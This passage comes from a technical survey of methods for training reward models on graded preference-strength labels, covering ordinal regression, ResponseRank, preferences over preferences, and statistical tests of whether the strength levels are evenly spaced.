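Afsharrad and colleagues present their use of this model as the first principled framework for training reward models on strength levels. They also write that nobody had applied ordinal regression to preference learning. The second claim is wrong if preference learning includes the statistics of paired comparisons.

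The tie model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 is an ordered logit with thresholds at log λ and −log λ, where a larger λ means more ties. In 1970, Davidson proposed a model of ties in which the comparisons with a winner still split as Bradley-Terry predicts. In a threshold model, they split more unevenly. In the example above, 77% of the labels that name a winner favour A, whereas Bradley-Terry predicts 73% for a gap of 1.

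Tutz extended the Bradley-Terry model to ordered responses in 1986. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, discussed two types of model for a scale with weak, moderate and strong preference in each direction and "no preference" in the middle, the same seven levels as in the table. Special cases of these models become the Bradley-Terry model when the scale has only two levels. Agresti also accounted for labels from the same rater being related, which Afsharrad and colleagues do not. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the field, includes ordinal comparisons as a regular topic.

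Afsharrad and colleagues cite McCullagh but none of this work. Their claim is easier to defend if it is limited to reward models, although Liu and colleagues had already derived a loss for graded labels from an explicit condition on how the labels relate to people's preferences. Reward modelling does raise new problems, because a classical study estimates one number for each of a few treatments from many comparisons of each, whereas a reward model has billions of parameters and often gets a single label per pair, so it can fit labels that are mostly noise.

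### Training rewards and thresholds together

The main loss in Afsharrad and colleagues' method is the negative logarithm of the probability that the ordered logit assigns to the observed label. For "much better" in the example, that probability is σ(d − 3), so the loss is −log σ(d − 3). This is Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the method estimates the 3 during training.

For lower levels, the likelihood loss adds an upper limit. A label with thresholds ζ and ζ′ pushes the gap wider by

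σ(ζ − d) − σ(d − ζ′)

The first term is the push of a margin loss with margin ζ, and the second pulls the gap back from the upper threshold. The two terms cancel when the gap is halfway between the two thresholds, at 0.8 for "slightly better" and 2.1 for "better". The next table gives the push for each label in favour of A. Negative numbers mean that training narrows the gap.

| Current gap d | Tie | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
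|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.79 | −0.36 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.86 | 0.12 |

Under the margin loss, a "slightly better" label is evidence that the perceived difference was at least a certain size, and under the likelihood loss it is also evidence that the difference was no larger. If a reward model scored the bread answer without a resting time 5 log-odds below the complete one, a "slightly better" label under the likelihood loss would pull the two scores together almost as hard as any single label can. In the earlier example, where three annotators marked A as slightly better and the fourth chose the top level for B, the best-fitting gap with these thresholds is +0.11, close to a draw.

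Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro introduced for ordinal regression in 2005. For each of the six thresholds, it adds a logistic penalty that is large when the gap is on the wrong side. A prediction that is wrong by four levels therefore gets a larger penalty than one that is wrong by one. The signs are worth checking before implementing the loss, because the formula as printed gives ties and "slightly better" the same loss. To match the probability formula, the loss for a "slightly better" label has to treat above 0.4 as the correct side of that threshold.

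The all-threshold loss learns the thresholds but keeps a form of equal spacing. Moving a label up one level moves it past one threshold, which always raises the push on the gap by 1 because σ(ζ − d) and σ(d − ζ) add up to 1. When labels for a pair conflict, the best gap therefore depends only on their mean under the codes −3 to 3, and the thresholds determine which gap corresponds to which mean. For example, three labels of 1 and one of −3 average 0, so the best gap is 0 for any set of thresholds that mirror each other around zero, just as it is with the weights 1, 2 and 3. Under the likelihood loss, the best gap does not depend only on the mean.

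#### Mirrored thresholds

A developer can estimate all six thresholds separately or require each negative threshold to mirror a positive one, which leaves three to estimate. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must mirror each other if each label is as likely at a gap of r as the opposite label (for example, "B better" for "A better") is at a gap of −r.

They suggest that this symmetry might fail because people are more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. But "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same label on these scales. Separate thresholds can instead capture a difference between positions, such as annotators using "much better" more readily for the second answer than for the first. If the order of the answers is random, a developer usually wants the reward model to ignore this difference.

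#### Keeping the thresholds in order

Ordinary training might move one threshold past another, which would give a level a negative probability. To prevent this, Afsharrad and colleagues train unrestricted numbers α and build the thresholds from them:

ζ₁ = exp(α₁), ζ₂ = ζ₁ + exp(α₂), ζ₃ = ζ₂ + exp(α₃)

An exponential is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order whatever values α takes. Thresholds of 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0 correspond to α values of −0.92, −0.22 and 0.59. The learning rate for the thresholds is 0.001, a thousand times the rate for the rest of the reward model.

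A simpler procedure is to train a reward model with one of the older losses, freeze it, and then fit thresholds to its reward gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer2 with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. On 448 test pairs, the best of these models predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% for joint training. The best within-one-level figures were 48.7% for the frozen models and 72.5% for joint training.

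The comparison somewhat disadvantages the frozen models, because their thresholds were fitted on the same pairs used to train their rewards. Reward models typically give wider gaps to pairs they were trained on, so thresholds fitted to those gaps will be too far apart for new pairs. The margin model was within one level on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would test the simpler procedure more fairly.

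### Why the scale can grow without limit

Suppose a pair labelled "better" has a gap of 2, inside the range from 1.2 to 3.0. The ordered logit gives the label a probability of only 0.42, because the assumed noise often moves the perceived difference out of the range. Multiplying every reward and threshold by the same number greater than 1 keeps the gap inside its range but increases its distance from both ends, while the noise stays the same.

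| Multiplier | Gap | Range for "better" | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 to 6.0 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.0 to 15.0 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 20 | 12.0 to 30.0 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair has a reward gap inside the range for its label, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as that number grows, so no finite set of rewards and thresholds minimizes it. This holds for both the likelihood loss and the all-threshold loss.

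A label outside its range stops this growth, because its loss rises roughly in proportion to the multiplier. If annotators often gave different labels to the same pair, some labels would always be outside their ranges and the data would determine a scale. With only one label per pair, a large reward model can fit nearly all the labels, and the training data then contain little evidence that annotators are noisy. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has the same weakness when annotators always choose the same side.

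To stop the growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Beyond some point, raising the thresholds adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss. In a run on HelpSteer3 without the penalty, thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. With λ at 0.1 or 1, they settled. The best values of λ lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset.

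With λ at 0.1, the thresholds alternated between stable periods and quick shifts. Rewards were unreliable during the shifts, so Afsharrad and colleagues excluded models saved at those times from their evaluation. A developer who uses this method has to monitor the thresholds to know when to stop training.

The penalty applies only to the thresholds, so it does not guarantee that the rewards level off. For a pair labelled "much better", the loss −log σ(d − ζ₃) keeps falling as the gap d widens, whatever the value of ζ₃. If annotators always give a certain kind of pair the top label, no finite gap minimises the loss for pairs of that kind. In practice, the rewards did level off in the training data, at around 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

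### What the fitted spacing depends on

The penalty also changes the spacing. Its pull on a threshold is proportional to the threshold's size, so it pulls 7.5 times as hard on a threshold of 3.0 as on one of 0.4. How far each threshold moves also depends on how tightly the labels constrain it.

As a simplified example, suppose all pairs have a gap of 0, a very large number of labels follow the thresholds 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0, and a developer refits the thresholds with the rewards held fixed. The next table shows the result without a penalty, with a penalty of weight λ = 0.01 added to the average loss, and with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

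| Fit to the same labels | Thresholds | Range of "better" divided by range of "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, no penalty | 0.40, 1.20, 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Logistic curve, λ = 0.01 | 0.34, 1.00, 2.28 | 1.92 |
| Normal curve, no penalty | 0.25, 0.73, 1.67 | 1.93 |

The penalty makes the levels look more evenly spaced than they are. The distortion may be smaller at the same λ in real training, where the rewards can shrink along with the thresholds and preserve more of the original ratio. The choice of curve also changes how even the spacing looks. The normal and logistic fits reproduce the label frequencies equally well here, but they give different estimates of how much wider one range is than the other. A normal curve has thinner tails, so a smaller distance is enough to account for how few labels reach the top level.

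The labels may already contain an assumption about spacing. Afsharrad and colleagues' HelpSteer2 data have 9,125 pairs (8,677 for training and 448 for testing), which matches the number of tasks NVIDIA had before it removed those whose average preference rounded to 0. A 0 in these data therefore reflects disagreement about the winner rather than a tie. The other labels are rounded means, which tend towards the middle level, "better", so a threshold model fitted to them will tend to find a wider range for "better" than individual annotators use. Estimating annotators' own thresholds with ordinal regression requires their individual labels.

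### Ranking preferences within one annotator

Estimating a common set of thresholds requires "much better" to mean about the same thing from every annotator. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, requires only that, within one group of comparisons, a higher level usually goes with a larger difference. A group might contain all of one annotator's comparisons, or only those on texts of similar length.

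Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from strongest preference to weakest. It then adds an artificial last item, the anchor, with a fixed score of 0. Each other item's score is its reward gap, and training maximizes the probability of the observed order under the Plackett-Luce model. That model builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next item with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

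For one "much better" comparison with gap d₁ and one "slightly better" comparison with gap d₂, the probability of the correct order is

e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator comes from the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. The second factor equals σ(d₂), the Bradley-Terry probability for the weaker comparison. The anchor trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher in each pair, and the first factor also trains it to give the stronger preference a larger gap. If the gap is 2 for the stronger comparison and 1 for the weaker, the loss is 0.72. If the "slightly better" pair has the larger gap instead, the loss is 1.53. The plain loss is 0.44 in both cases.

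Kaufmann and colleagues prove that a group with a single comparison contributes the plain Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can therefore mix pairs that have strength labels with pairs that don't.

Replacing the codes 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 10 leaves every ranking unchanged, so it doesn't affect ResponseRank, though it does affect methods that use the codes as margins or weights. The reward gaps ResponseRank learns still depend on an assumed curve. Under Plackett-Luce, a comparison with gap d₁ ranks above one with gap d₂ with probability σ(d₁ − d₂). This assumes that people are as noisy in ranking two preferences as in choosing between two answers. If the reward model can reproduce every ranking, multiplying all its rewards by a constant greater than 1 lowers this loss too.

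#### Results with simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with known utilities, where shorter simulated response times meant stronger preferences. They multiplied the times in each group by a random factor to imitate annotators who work at different speeds. Across three ways of generating the data, ResponseRank used 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match the accuracy or strength recovery of a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of them.

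They also tried a regression that converted response times into utility differences with a fixed formula. It did worse than Bradley-Terry, which doesn't use response times, because the formula ignored differences in speed between groups. Ranking all comparisons in a single group also ignores those differences, but it still did slightly better than Bradley-Terry. In this experiment, converting a strength signal into numbers incorrectly was worse than ignoring it, but a partly wrong ordering was still useful.

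#### Results with human labels

The test on language-model answers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, with four labels per pair, and marked each preference as slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained each version 30 times on different splits of the data and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts.

| Source of the ranking | Result on RewardBench 2 compared with Bradley-Terry |
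|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated level, slight or clear | 0.6 points higher (p = 0.414) |
| Response time | No benefit |

With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final Bradley-Terry score. The result for stated levels, which is more relevant here, was much weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the levels are noisy and many comparisons had no other comparison to be ranked against. Two comparisons with the same level cannot be ranked, so on a two-level scale each ranking contains at most two comparisons. If an annotator marks 80 preferences as slight and 20 as clear, they provide 20 rankings, and the remaining 60 comparisons are trained with the plain loss.

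Part of the gain on MultiPref's own test pairs seems unrelated to preference strength. Random rankings also beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline there, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting, though they did not help on RewardBench 2. The gain from agreement also needs a stricter comparison, because the Bradley-Terry baseline used no strength information. Training it with the plain loss on all four votes separately would have given it the same information about agreement, since a three-to-one split already implies a reward gap of 1.10.

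Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models for four simulated control tasks, using differences in true return as the strength signal. The resulting policies generally improved, but with five runs per setting the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Strength levels produce many ties, which ResponseRank cannot use. A developer could instead ask directly which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose this question in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They draw on MACBETH, a decision-analysis method from 1994 that builds numerical scales from qualitative judgements about differences in attractiveness.

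Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and C to D, and says that the first preference is stronger. The reward gap between C and D then becomes the margin for the pair A and B:

loss = −log σ(d(A, B) − d(C, D))

If the current gap between C and D is 1.4, the A–B pair trains with a margin of 1.4. The margin comes from the model's rewards and changes as they change, so nobody has to choose a number for any level. Each update treats the C–D gap as fixed. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking or reversing that gap, although C is better than D.

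Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model without a separate reward model. The margins were unstable at first, so the researchers computed them from a slowly updated copy of the model and limited them to a range from zero to a maximum, in log-odds, that the developer has to choose.

The weaker preference in each question only supplies a margin, so how the questions pair preferences also determines how often each one trains the model. With random pairing, a preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in about 90% of its questions, while one at the tenth percentile is the stronger one in about 10%, so the first gets about nine times as many updates. Chittepu and colleagues compare random pairing to a resampled version of the scaled loss, and the implied weights are evenly spaced by rank. Their alternative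 removes this weighting by giving every preference the same number of weaker partners.

#### Results without human answers

The first experiment used AI-generated quality scores from the UltraFeedback dataset to determine which preference was stronger. The comparison below used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy is agreement with held-out preferences, and the win rate is how often a larger reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of a model trained without margins.

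| Training | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | – |
| Margins from the score differences | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Scaled loss from the score differences | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Preferences over preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Preferences over preferences, equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Random pairing used only the order of the scores but did about as well as margins from the actual scores. The 1.1-point difference in win rate is within the reported uncertainty. Equal representation gave much higher accuracy but led to answers that were preferred less often. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to its better performance on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

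In the second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger for random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. The win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins from the UltraFeedback scores, while accuracy was almost the same as with no margin. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it should be easier to choose consistently between two preferences than to rate them consistently, but no people made these comparisons in either experiment, so the results do not test this for human annotators.

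### Data and annotation costs

| Method | What the dataset must contain | Extra work for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | Strength levels that annotators use in roughly the same way | None |
| ResponseRank with stated levels | Strength levels and a record of who gave each one | None |
| ResponseRank with agreement | Several independent labels per pair, four in MultiPref | Further people judge every pair |
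| Preferences over preferences | Ordinary choices | About two questions per pair, each about two prompts and four answers |

The first two methods need only existing strength labels, and the likelihood loss adds only three to six parameters to the reward model. Ordinal regression still takes some computation, because the developer has to search for a suitable λ.

Preferences over preferences require the most attention per answer. At two questions per pair, the 7,118 pairs that NVIDIA kept in HelpSteer2-Preference would need about 14,000 further judgements. Equal representation would need many more, because a question counts only when the selected preference is the stronger one. A preference at the tenth percentile of strength would need about 20 questions to find two weaker partners. A developer could reduce the reading by asking annotators, after every second comparison, which of their last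 two preferences was stronger. Annotators would still remember the texts, and both preferences would come from the same person, so differences in how annotators use the scale would not matter.

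## Testing whether the levels are evenly spaced

A developer who wants to keep the codes 1, 2 and 3 instead of learning the spacing during training can test whether the levels are evenly spaced, using existing labels or a few hundred new ones. Each test assumes something about how people choose labels, so a test may fail because that assumption is wrong, even if the levels are evenly spaced.

### Log-odds at each level

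If the levels are evenly spaced in Bradley-Terry units, the log-odds that people prefer the chosen answer should rise by the same amount from each level to the next. *Llama 2* contains figures for a rough version of this test. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and reported how often each agreed with held-out labels at each level. Meta did not convert these accuracies to log-odds, so the table below adds the log-odds in brackets.

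| Reward model and test labels | Negligibly better / unsure | Slightly better | Better | Significantly better | Steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness labels | 54.7% (0.19) | 60.9% (0.44) | 67.5% (0.73) | 80.7% (1.43) | 0.25, 0.29, 0.70 |
| Safety model, safety labels | 55.3% (0.21) | 65.7% (0.65) | 76.3% (1.17) | 94.3% (2.81) | 0.44, 0.52, 1.64 |
| Safety model, helpfulness labels | 52.2% (0.09) | 53.8% (0.15) | 57.5% (0.30) | 64.6% (0.60) | 0.06, 0.15, 0.30 |
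| Helpfulness model, safety labels | 54.5% (0.18) | 63.8% (0.57) | 73.2% (1.00) | 89.9% (2.19) | 0.39, 0.44, 1.18 |

In the first two rows, where each model predicts the kind of label it was built for, the last step is more than twice as large as either of the others. It is also the largest step in percentage points, so switching to that unit does not make the levels even. For helpfulness, the log-odds of the top three levels are in the ratio 1 to 1.6 to 3.2, so the usual codes 1, 2, 3 are about right for "significantly better" but too high for "better". For safety, the ratio is 1 to 1.8 to 4.3.

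Repeating the calculation requires enough pairs at each level to distinguish uneven steps from noise. With n pairs at a level and an accuracy of p, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(n p (1 − p)). In Meta's helpfulness figures, the last step is 0.41 larger than the one before it. The standard error of that difference would be 0.17 with 1,000 pairs at each level. With 200 pairs it would be 0.38, which is too large to conclude that the steps differ.

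Meta's figures from 2023 measure a model's accuracy, which only roughly approximates the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. For example, the same helpfulness labels, and so the same annotator preferences, give a top level of 1.43 with one model and 0.60 with the other (bottom half of the table).

A model's mistakes can also make evenly spaced levels look uneven. Suppose that the true shares of people who prefer the better answer at three levels are 73%, 88% and 95%, which are about 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds. The next table shows the accuracy of a model that sometimes picks the less popular answer.

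| How often the model picks the more popular answer | Accuracy at the three levels | Log-odds | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 73%, 88%, 95% | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 80% at every level | 64%, 73%, 77% | 0.57, 0.99, 1.22 | 0.42, 0.23 |
| 70%, 80% and 95% | 59%, 73%, 91% | 0.37, 0.99, 2.28 | 0.61, 1.29 |

In the last row, evenly spaced levels produce a top step twice as large as the one below it, only because the model is better at judging pairs with an obvious winner. Meta's pattern could have the same cause. The margin Meta used may also have contributed, since Meta found that it could improve accuracy especially on pairs that were easier to separate.

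Replacing the model with people removes these errors, but a subtler one remains if the same annotator chooses both the winner and the strength level. Suppose annotators with the thresholds 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0 from the ordered logit example label a single pair with a gap of 1 in favour of A. Always guessing A would match 67% of the "slightly better" labels, 80% of the "better" labels and 87% of the "much better" labels. The accuracy rises with the level even though every label concerns the same two answers, because people who mistakenly prefer B rarely think it is much better.

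A cleaner test takes the level from one annotator and the choices from the others. For example, a team takes all pairs that the first annotator marked "better", counts how often the other annotators chose the same answer, and converts that share to log-odds. NVIDIA used three to five annotators per pair, so a team could run this test on the raw labels. After NVIDIA's filtering, the remaining annotators agree on the winner of every pair, so the log-odds would be infinite at all three levels.

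Each level mixes pairs with different gaps. If half the pairs at a level have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 5, people choose the better answer 86% of the time on average. Converting that rate to log-odds gives a gap of 1.8, but the true average is 3. The top level has no upper limit and probably has the widest mix, so its true average gap may be larger than the calculated one.

### Three answers to one prompt

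Utility differences have to add up, and a team can use this to test the widths of the levels without converting anything to probabilities. Suppose an annotator says "slightly better" for differences up to w, "better" for differences from w to 2w, and "significantly better" for anything above 2w. If A beats B slightly and B beats C slightly, then

u(A) − u(C) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] ≤ w + w = 2w

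If the levels are evenly spaced, "slightly better" covers utility differences up to some width w, "better" covers differences from w to 2w, and "significantly better" covers anything larger. Suppose an annotator labels A "slightly better" than B and B "slightly better" than C. The two differences add up to at most 2w, so A cannot be "significantly better" than C. An annotator who gives that label anyway has a narrower range for "better" than for "slightly better", or has judged at least one pair inconsistently. If A is "better" than B and B is "better" than C, both differences exceed w, so A must be "significantly better" than C. An annotator who labels A only "better" than C has a wider range for "better" than for "slightly better", or has again judged a pair inconsistently.

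| A over B | B over C | A over C with equal widths | Label that points to unequal widths | Labels that no thresholds allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | Slightly | Slightly or better | Significantly | None |
| Slightly | Better | Better or significantly | None | Slightly |
| Better | Better | Significantly | Better | Slightly |
| Significantly | Any level | Significantly | None | Slightly or better |

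The labels in the last column contradict any fixed set of thresholds, whether evenly or unevenly spaced, so their frequency gives a rough idea of how inconsistent the annotator is. If they are as common as the labels in the fourth column, the triads give little evidence about spacing.

This version of the test treats each level as a range. Read literally, the formula c × k is much stricter, because it requires two "slightly better" steps to always add up to exactly one "better". Almost any real set of triads would contradict that, so testing ranges is fairer. The rules also depend on the scale. On Llama 2's four-level scale, two "negligibly better" steps cannot add up to a "better", but two "slightly better" steps can add up to a "significantly better", because "slightly better" no longer starts at zero.

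Labels that follow NVIDIA's guidelines would probably fail the test at the middle level. The guidelines allow nothing stronger than "better" for correct answers that differ only in clarity. If A, B and C are correct answers about bread dough, each clearer than the next, an annotator who follows the guidelines will mark A as "better" than B, B as "better" than C, and A as only "better" than C.

Noise makes the test much weaker. If w is 1 log-odds, A is 0.8 above B, and B is 0.8 above C, then the true difference between A and C is 1.6, below the threshold of 2. With the noise that the ordered logit assumes, an annotator will still perceive a difference above 2 in 40% of judgements. Even the median of seven independent judgements would be "significantly better" 29% of the time. A few forbidden triads therefore don't show that the levels are unevenly spaced. A team can instead fit equal-width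 thresholds to all the labels, simulate triads from the fitted model, and check whether the real data contain more of the forbidden labels than the simulated data do.

Most teams would have to collect triads specifically for this test. Comparing every pair among three answers to each of 100 prompts takes 300 comparisons. The same annotator should label all three comparisons in a triad, and they should be shown far enough apart that the annotator does not infer the third label from the first two.

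### Free against equally spaced thresholds

The previous two tests use only part of the data, but ordinal regression can use every strength label. A team can fit it twice, once with free thresholds and once with thresholds forced to be evenly spaced. If the levels are evenly spaced, the second model should predict new labels as well as the first.

A third version is closer to the literal meaning of the codes. It assumes that annotators round each perceived difference to the nearest multiple of c, so the thresholds are 0.5c, 1.5c and 2.5c. This fixes where the scale starts as well as the step size. The next table compares the three versions on the simplified ordered logit example, where every pair has a gap of 0 and the true thresholds are 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0. The loss is the average negative log of the probability given to each label.

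| Thresholds | Free numbers | Best fit | Average loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3 | 0.40, 1.20, 3.00 | 1.83 |
| Equal steps | 2 | 0.39, 1.48, 2.57 | 1.89 |
| Multiples of c | 1 | 0.50, 1.50, 2.50 | 1.90 |

The equal-step model fits worse mainly because it predicts too few "better" labels. On a test set of 448 labels, the size Afsharrad and colleagues used for HelpSteer2, the first two rows would differ in loss by about 3.5 standard errors. A real test would have less power because a team has to estimate the gaps, and errors in those estimates blur the boundaries between levels.

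*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) shows how one program can fit the model with or without even spacing. It models a decision-analysis method in which people express the strength of a preference as a number of cards. It builds the thresholds from positive increments, as Afsharrad and colleagues do. If the increments can differ, one card can stand for different amounts at different points on the scale. Setting all the increments equal gives the evenly spaced model.

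How a team obtains the gaps matters more than the program it uses. If the team trains the rewards and thresholds together, the rewards can adapt to whatever thresholds it imposes. For example, a pair marked "better" can have a gap of 2.1 if the thresholds for that label are 1.2 and 3.0, or a gap of 2.0 if they are 1.48 and 2.57. The two models may then predict labels for isolated pairs almost equally well, even if the levels are uneven.

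A safer procedure uses three sets of pairs. The team trains a reward model on the first set with the plain loss, so that no coding influences the gaps, and then freezes the model. On the second set, it fits both sets of thresholds, along with one number that rescales all the gaps, because reward models are often overconfident. It then compares the losses on the third set. Freezing the model also reduces the need for a threshold penalty, which would pull the thresholds towards even spacing.

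This procedure measures spacing in the units of the plain reward model, so that model's errors affect the result. It also assumes that the noise follows a logistic curve. Repeating the procedure with a normal curve shows whether the result depends on that assumption. If it does, the result deserves little weight.

### Retraining with other codings

A developer may mainly need to know whether uneven spacing would change a decision. The developer can train the same reward model once with each of several codings that keep the levels in order, such as (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 6) and (1, 5, 6), and check which conclusions hold under all of them. Examples of such conclusions are that one language model's answers score higher than another's, or that one answer is the best of sixteen. If a conclusion holds under all the codings, the developer can rely on it without knowing the true spacing, although this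 does not show that the levels are evenly spaced.

When the codes serve as margins, changing their spacing usually changes their average size too. If the three levels are equally common, the margins 1, 2, 6 average 3 and the margins 1, 2, 3 average 2, so the first set should be multiplied by 2/3 before the comparison. Otherwise a difference between the models could come from the larger average margin rather than the spacing.

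The comparison should include a model trained on the plain loss. *When Less Is More* (2025), a statistical study of comparisons with several ordered levels, argues that binary feedback can recover a ranking better than ordinal feedback can. If the plain loss does as well as every coding, the choice of coding matters little.

Each coding also needs several training runs. Across 30 runs of Kaufmann and colleagues' plain-loss baseline, RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With three runs per coding, the difference between two codings would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, enough to hide most plausible effects. Using 30 runs per coding would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. Using the same data splits and random seeds for every coding should reduce the noise further.

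Kaufmann and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on ResponseRank. To measure agreement among four annotators, they counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, then tried 0.25 and 0.75 for slight preferences. Changing this value can change which of two pairs counts as the stronger preference. For example, four slight votes for the same answer score 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, while three clear votes for one answer and one clear vote for the other always score 0.5. The results were largely robust to the choice. However, ResponseRank uses only the order of the scores, and most pairs keep their order, so a loss that uses the numbers directly could be more sensitive.

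An accuracy benchmark may also be too insensitive to show whether the levels are evenly spaced. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label one level up or down, their model averaged 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% when trained on the original labels. Developers who need the size of the reward gaps should compare the gaps themselves, or the answers each reward model selects.

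### Separate ratings of each answer

A team can also compare the strength levels with separate ratings of each answer, such as HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings. If the levels are evenly spaced, the average difference between the two answers' ratings should grow by the same amount from one level to the next. Wang and colleagues report that 58.0% of slight preferences had a difference of one point, and 93.4% of strong preferences had a difference of three or four. This roughly fits coding slight preferences as 1 and strong preferences as 3, but whether the steps are equal depends on where the middle level, "better", falls between them.

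They also report a correlation of 0.90 between the preferences and the rating differences, but most of it can come from agreement about which answer is better, because both measures have a sign. Suppose the two measures always favour the same answer, and both strength levels and rating differences take the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Even if the strength of the preference were unrelated to the size of the rating difference, the correlation would be 0.86. A team should therefore drop the signs before computing the correlation, or look at the average rating difference at each level.

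The comparison is also circular. Annotators rated both answers before stating their preference, so someone who had just given a 4 and a 2 had a reason to choose "better". A close match may show only that annotators were consistent with their own ratings. Even if different people supplied the ratings, the test would still assume that the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale equals the step from 4 to 5. If both scales are uneven in the same way, they can match perfectly.

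A team could test the spacing against a measure that has its own unit, rather than against another set of ordered labels. For example, it could ask editors how many minutes they would need to bring the worse answer up to the standard of the better one. Editing time is not the same as utility, since a dangerous error may take seconds to correct.

### Pearson Distance Correlation

To compare how well reward models trained with different codings learned the sizes of utility differences, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation. This is the ordinary correlation, across many pairs of items, between the absolute difference in true utility, |u(x) − u(x′)|, and the absolute difference in predicted reward, |r(x) − r(x′)|. A value of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about distances.

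If three answers have true utilities of 3, 1 and 0, the differences are 2 between the first and second, 1 between the second and third, and 3 between the first and third.

| Predicted rewards | Pairs ranked correctly | Predicted differences | Pearson Distance Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 3 of 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 3 of 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| −3, −1, 0 | 0 of 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 |

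The second model ranks every pair correctly but gets the spacing wrong, which accuracy does not detect. The third ranks every pair backwards and still scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant does not change the score, so the measure cannot show whether the rewards have the right unit.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, even a model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored well above zero, so it had learned something about the distances between utilities from choices alone. Nobody has true utilities for real answers, so they suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on the whole of a large dataset and using its rewards as a substitute when evaluating models trained on smaller parts of that dataset.

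That substitute measures distances in units of agreement among annotators, and it may be wrong in the same cases as the models it is meant to test. It cannot show that "much better" means three times the utility difference of "slightly better". A team using it should compare only answers to the same prompt, since rewards are not comparable across prompts.

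## How the trained reward models differ

Developers rarely test the spacing of strength levels. More often they train reward models with several losses and keep the one that most often predicts the preferred response in held-out pairs. Meta, NVIDIA, and Afsharrad and colleagues have published such comparisons, which found mostly small differences. None of the comparisons kept the loss fixed and changed only the spacing.

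### What pairwise accuracy can detect

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. It depends only on the sign of each reward gap. Replacing every reward r with e^r turns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 into 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 but doesn't change the accuracy. A reward model can therefore have perfect accuracy and still score the bread answer that lacks a resting time almost as low as the one claiming that resting kills the yeast.

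The codes can affect accuracy indirectly, because they determine which pairs the model fits when it cannot fit them all. In the earlier example, where length was the only difference the model could detect, the weights 1, 2, 3 led it to penalise length and the weights 1, 2, 6 led it to reward length. Those two models would rank new pairs differently, and one would probably be more accurate. Its higher accuracy would show only that its coding was better for ranking, not that "significantly better" stands for three or six times the utility difference of "slightly better". Two models could also be equally accurate without having learned the same utility differences.

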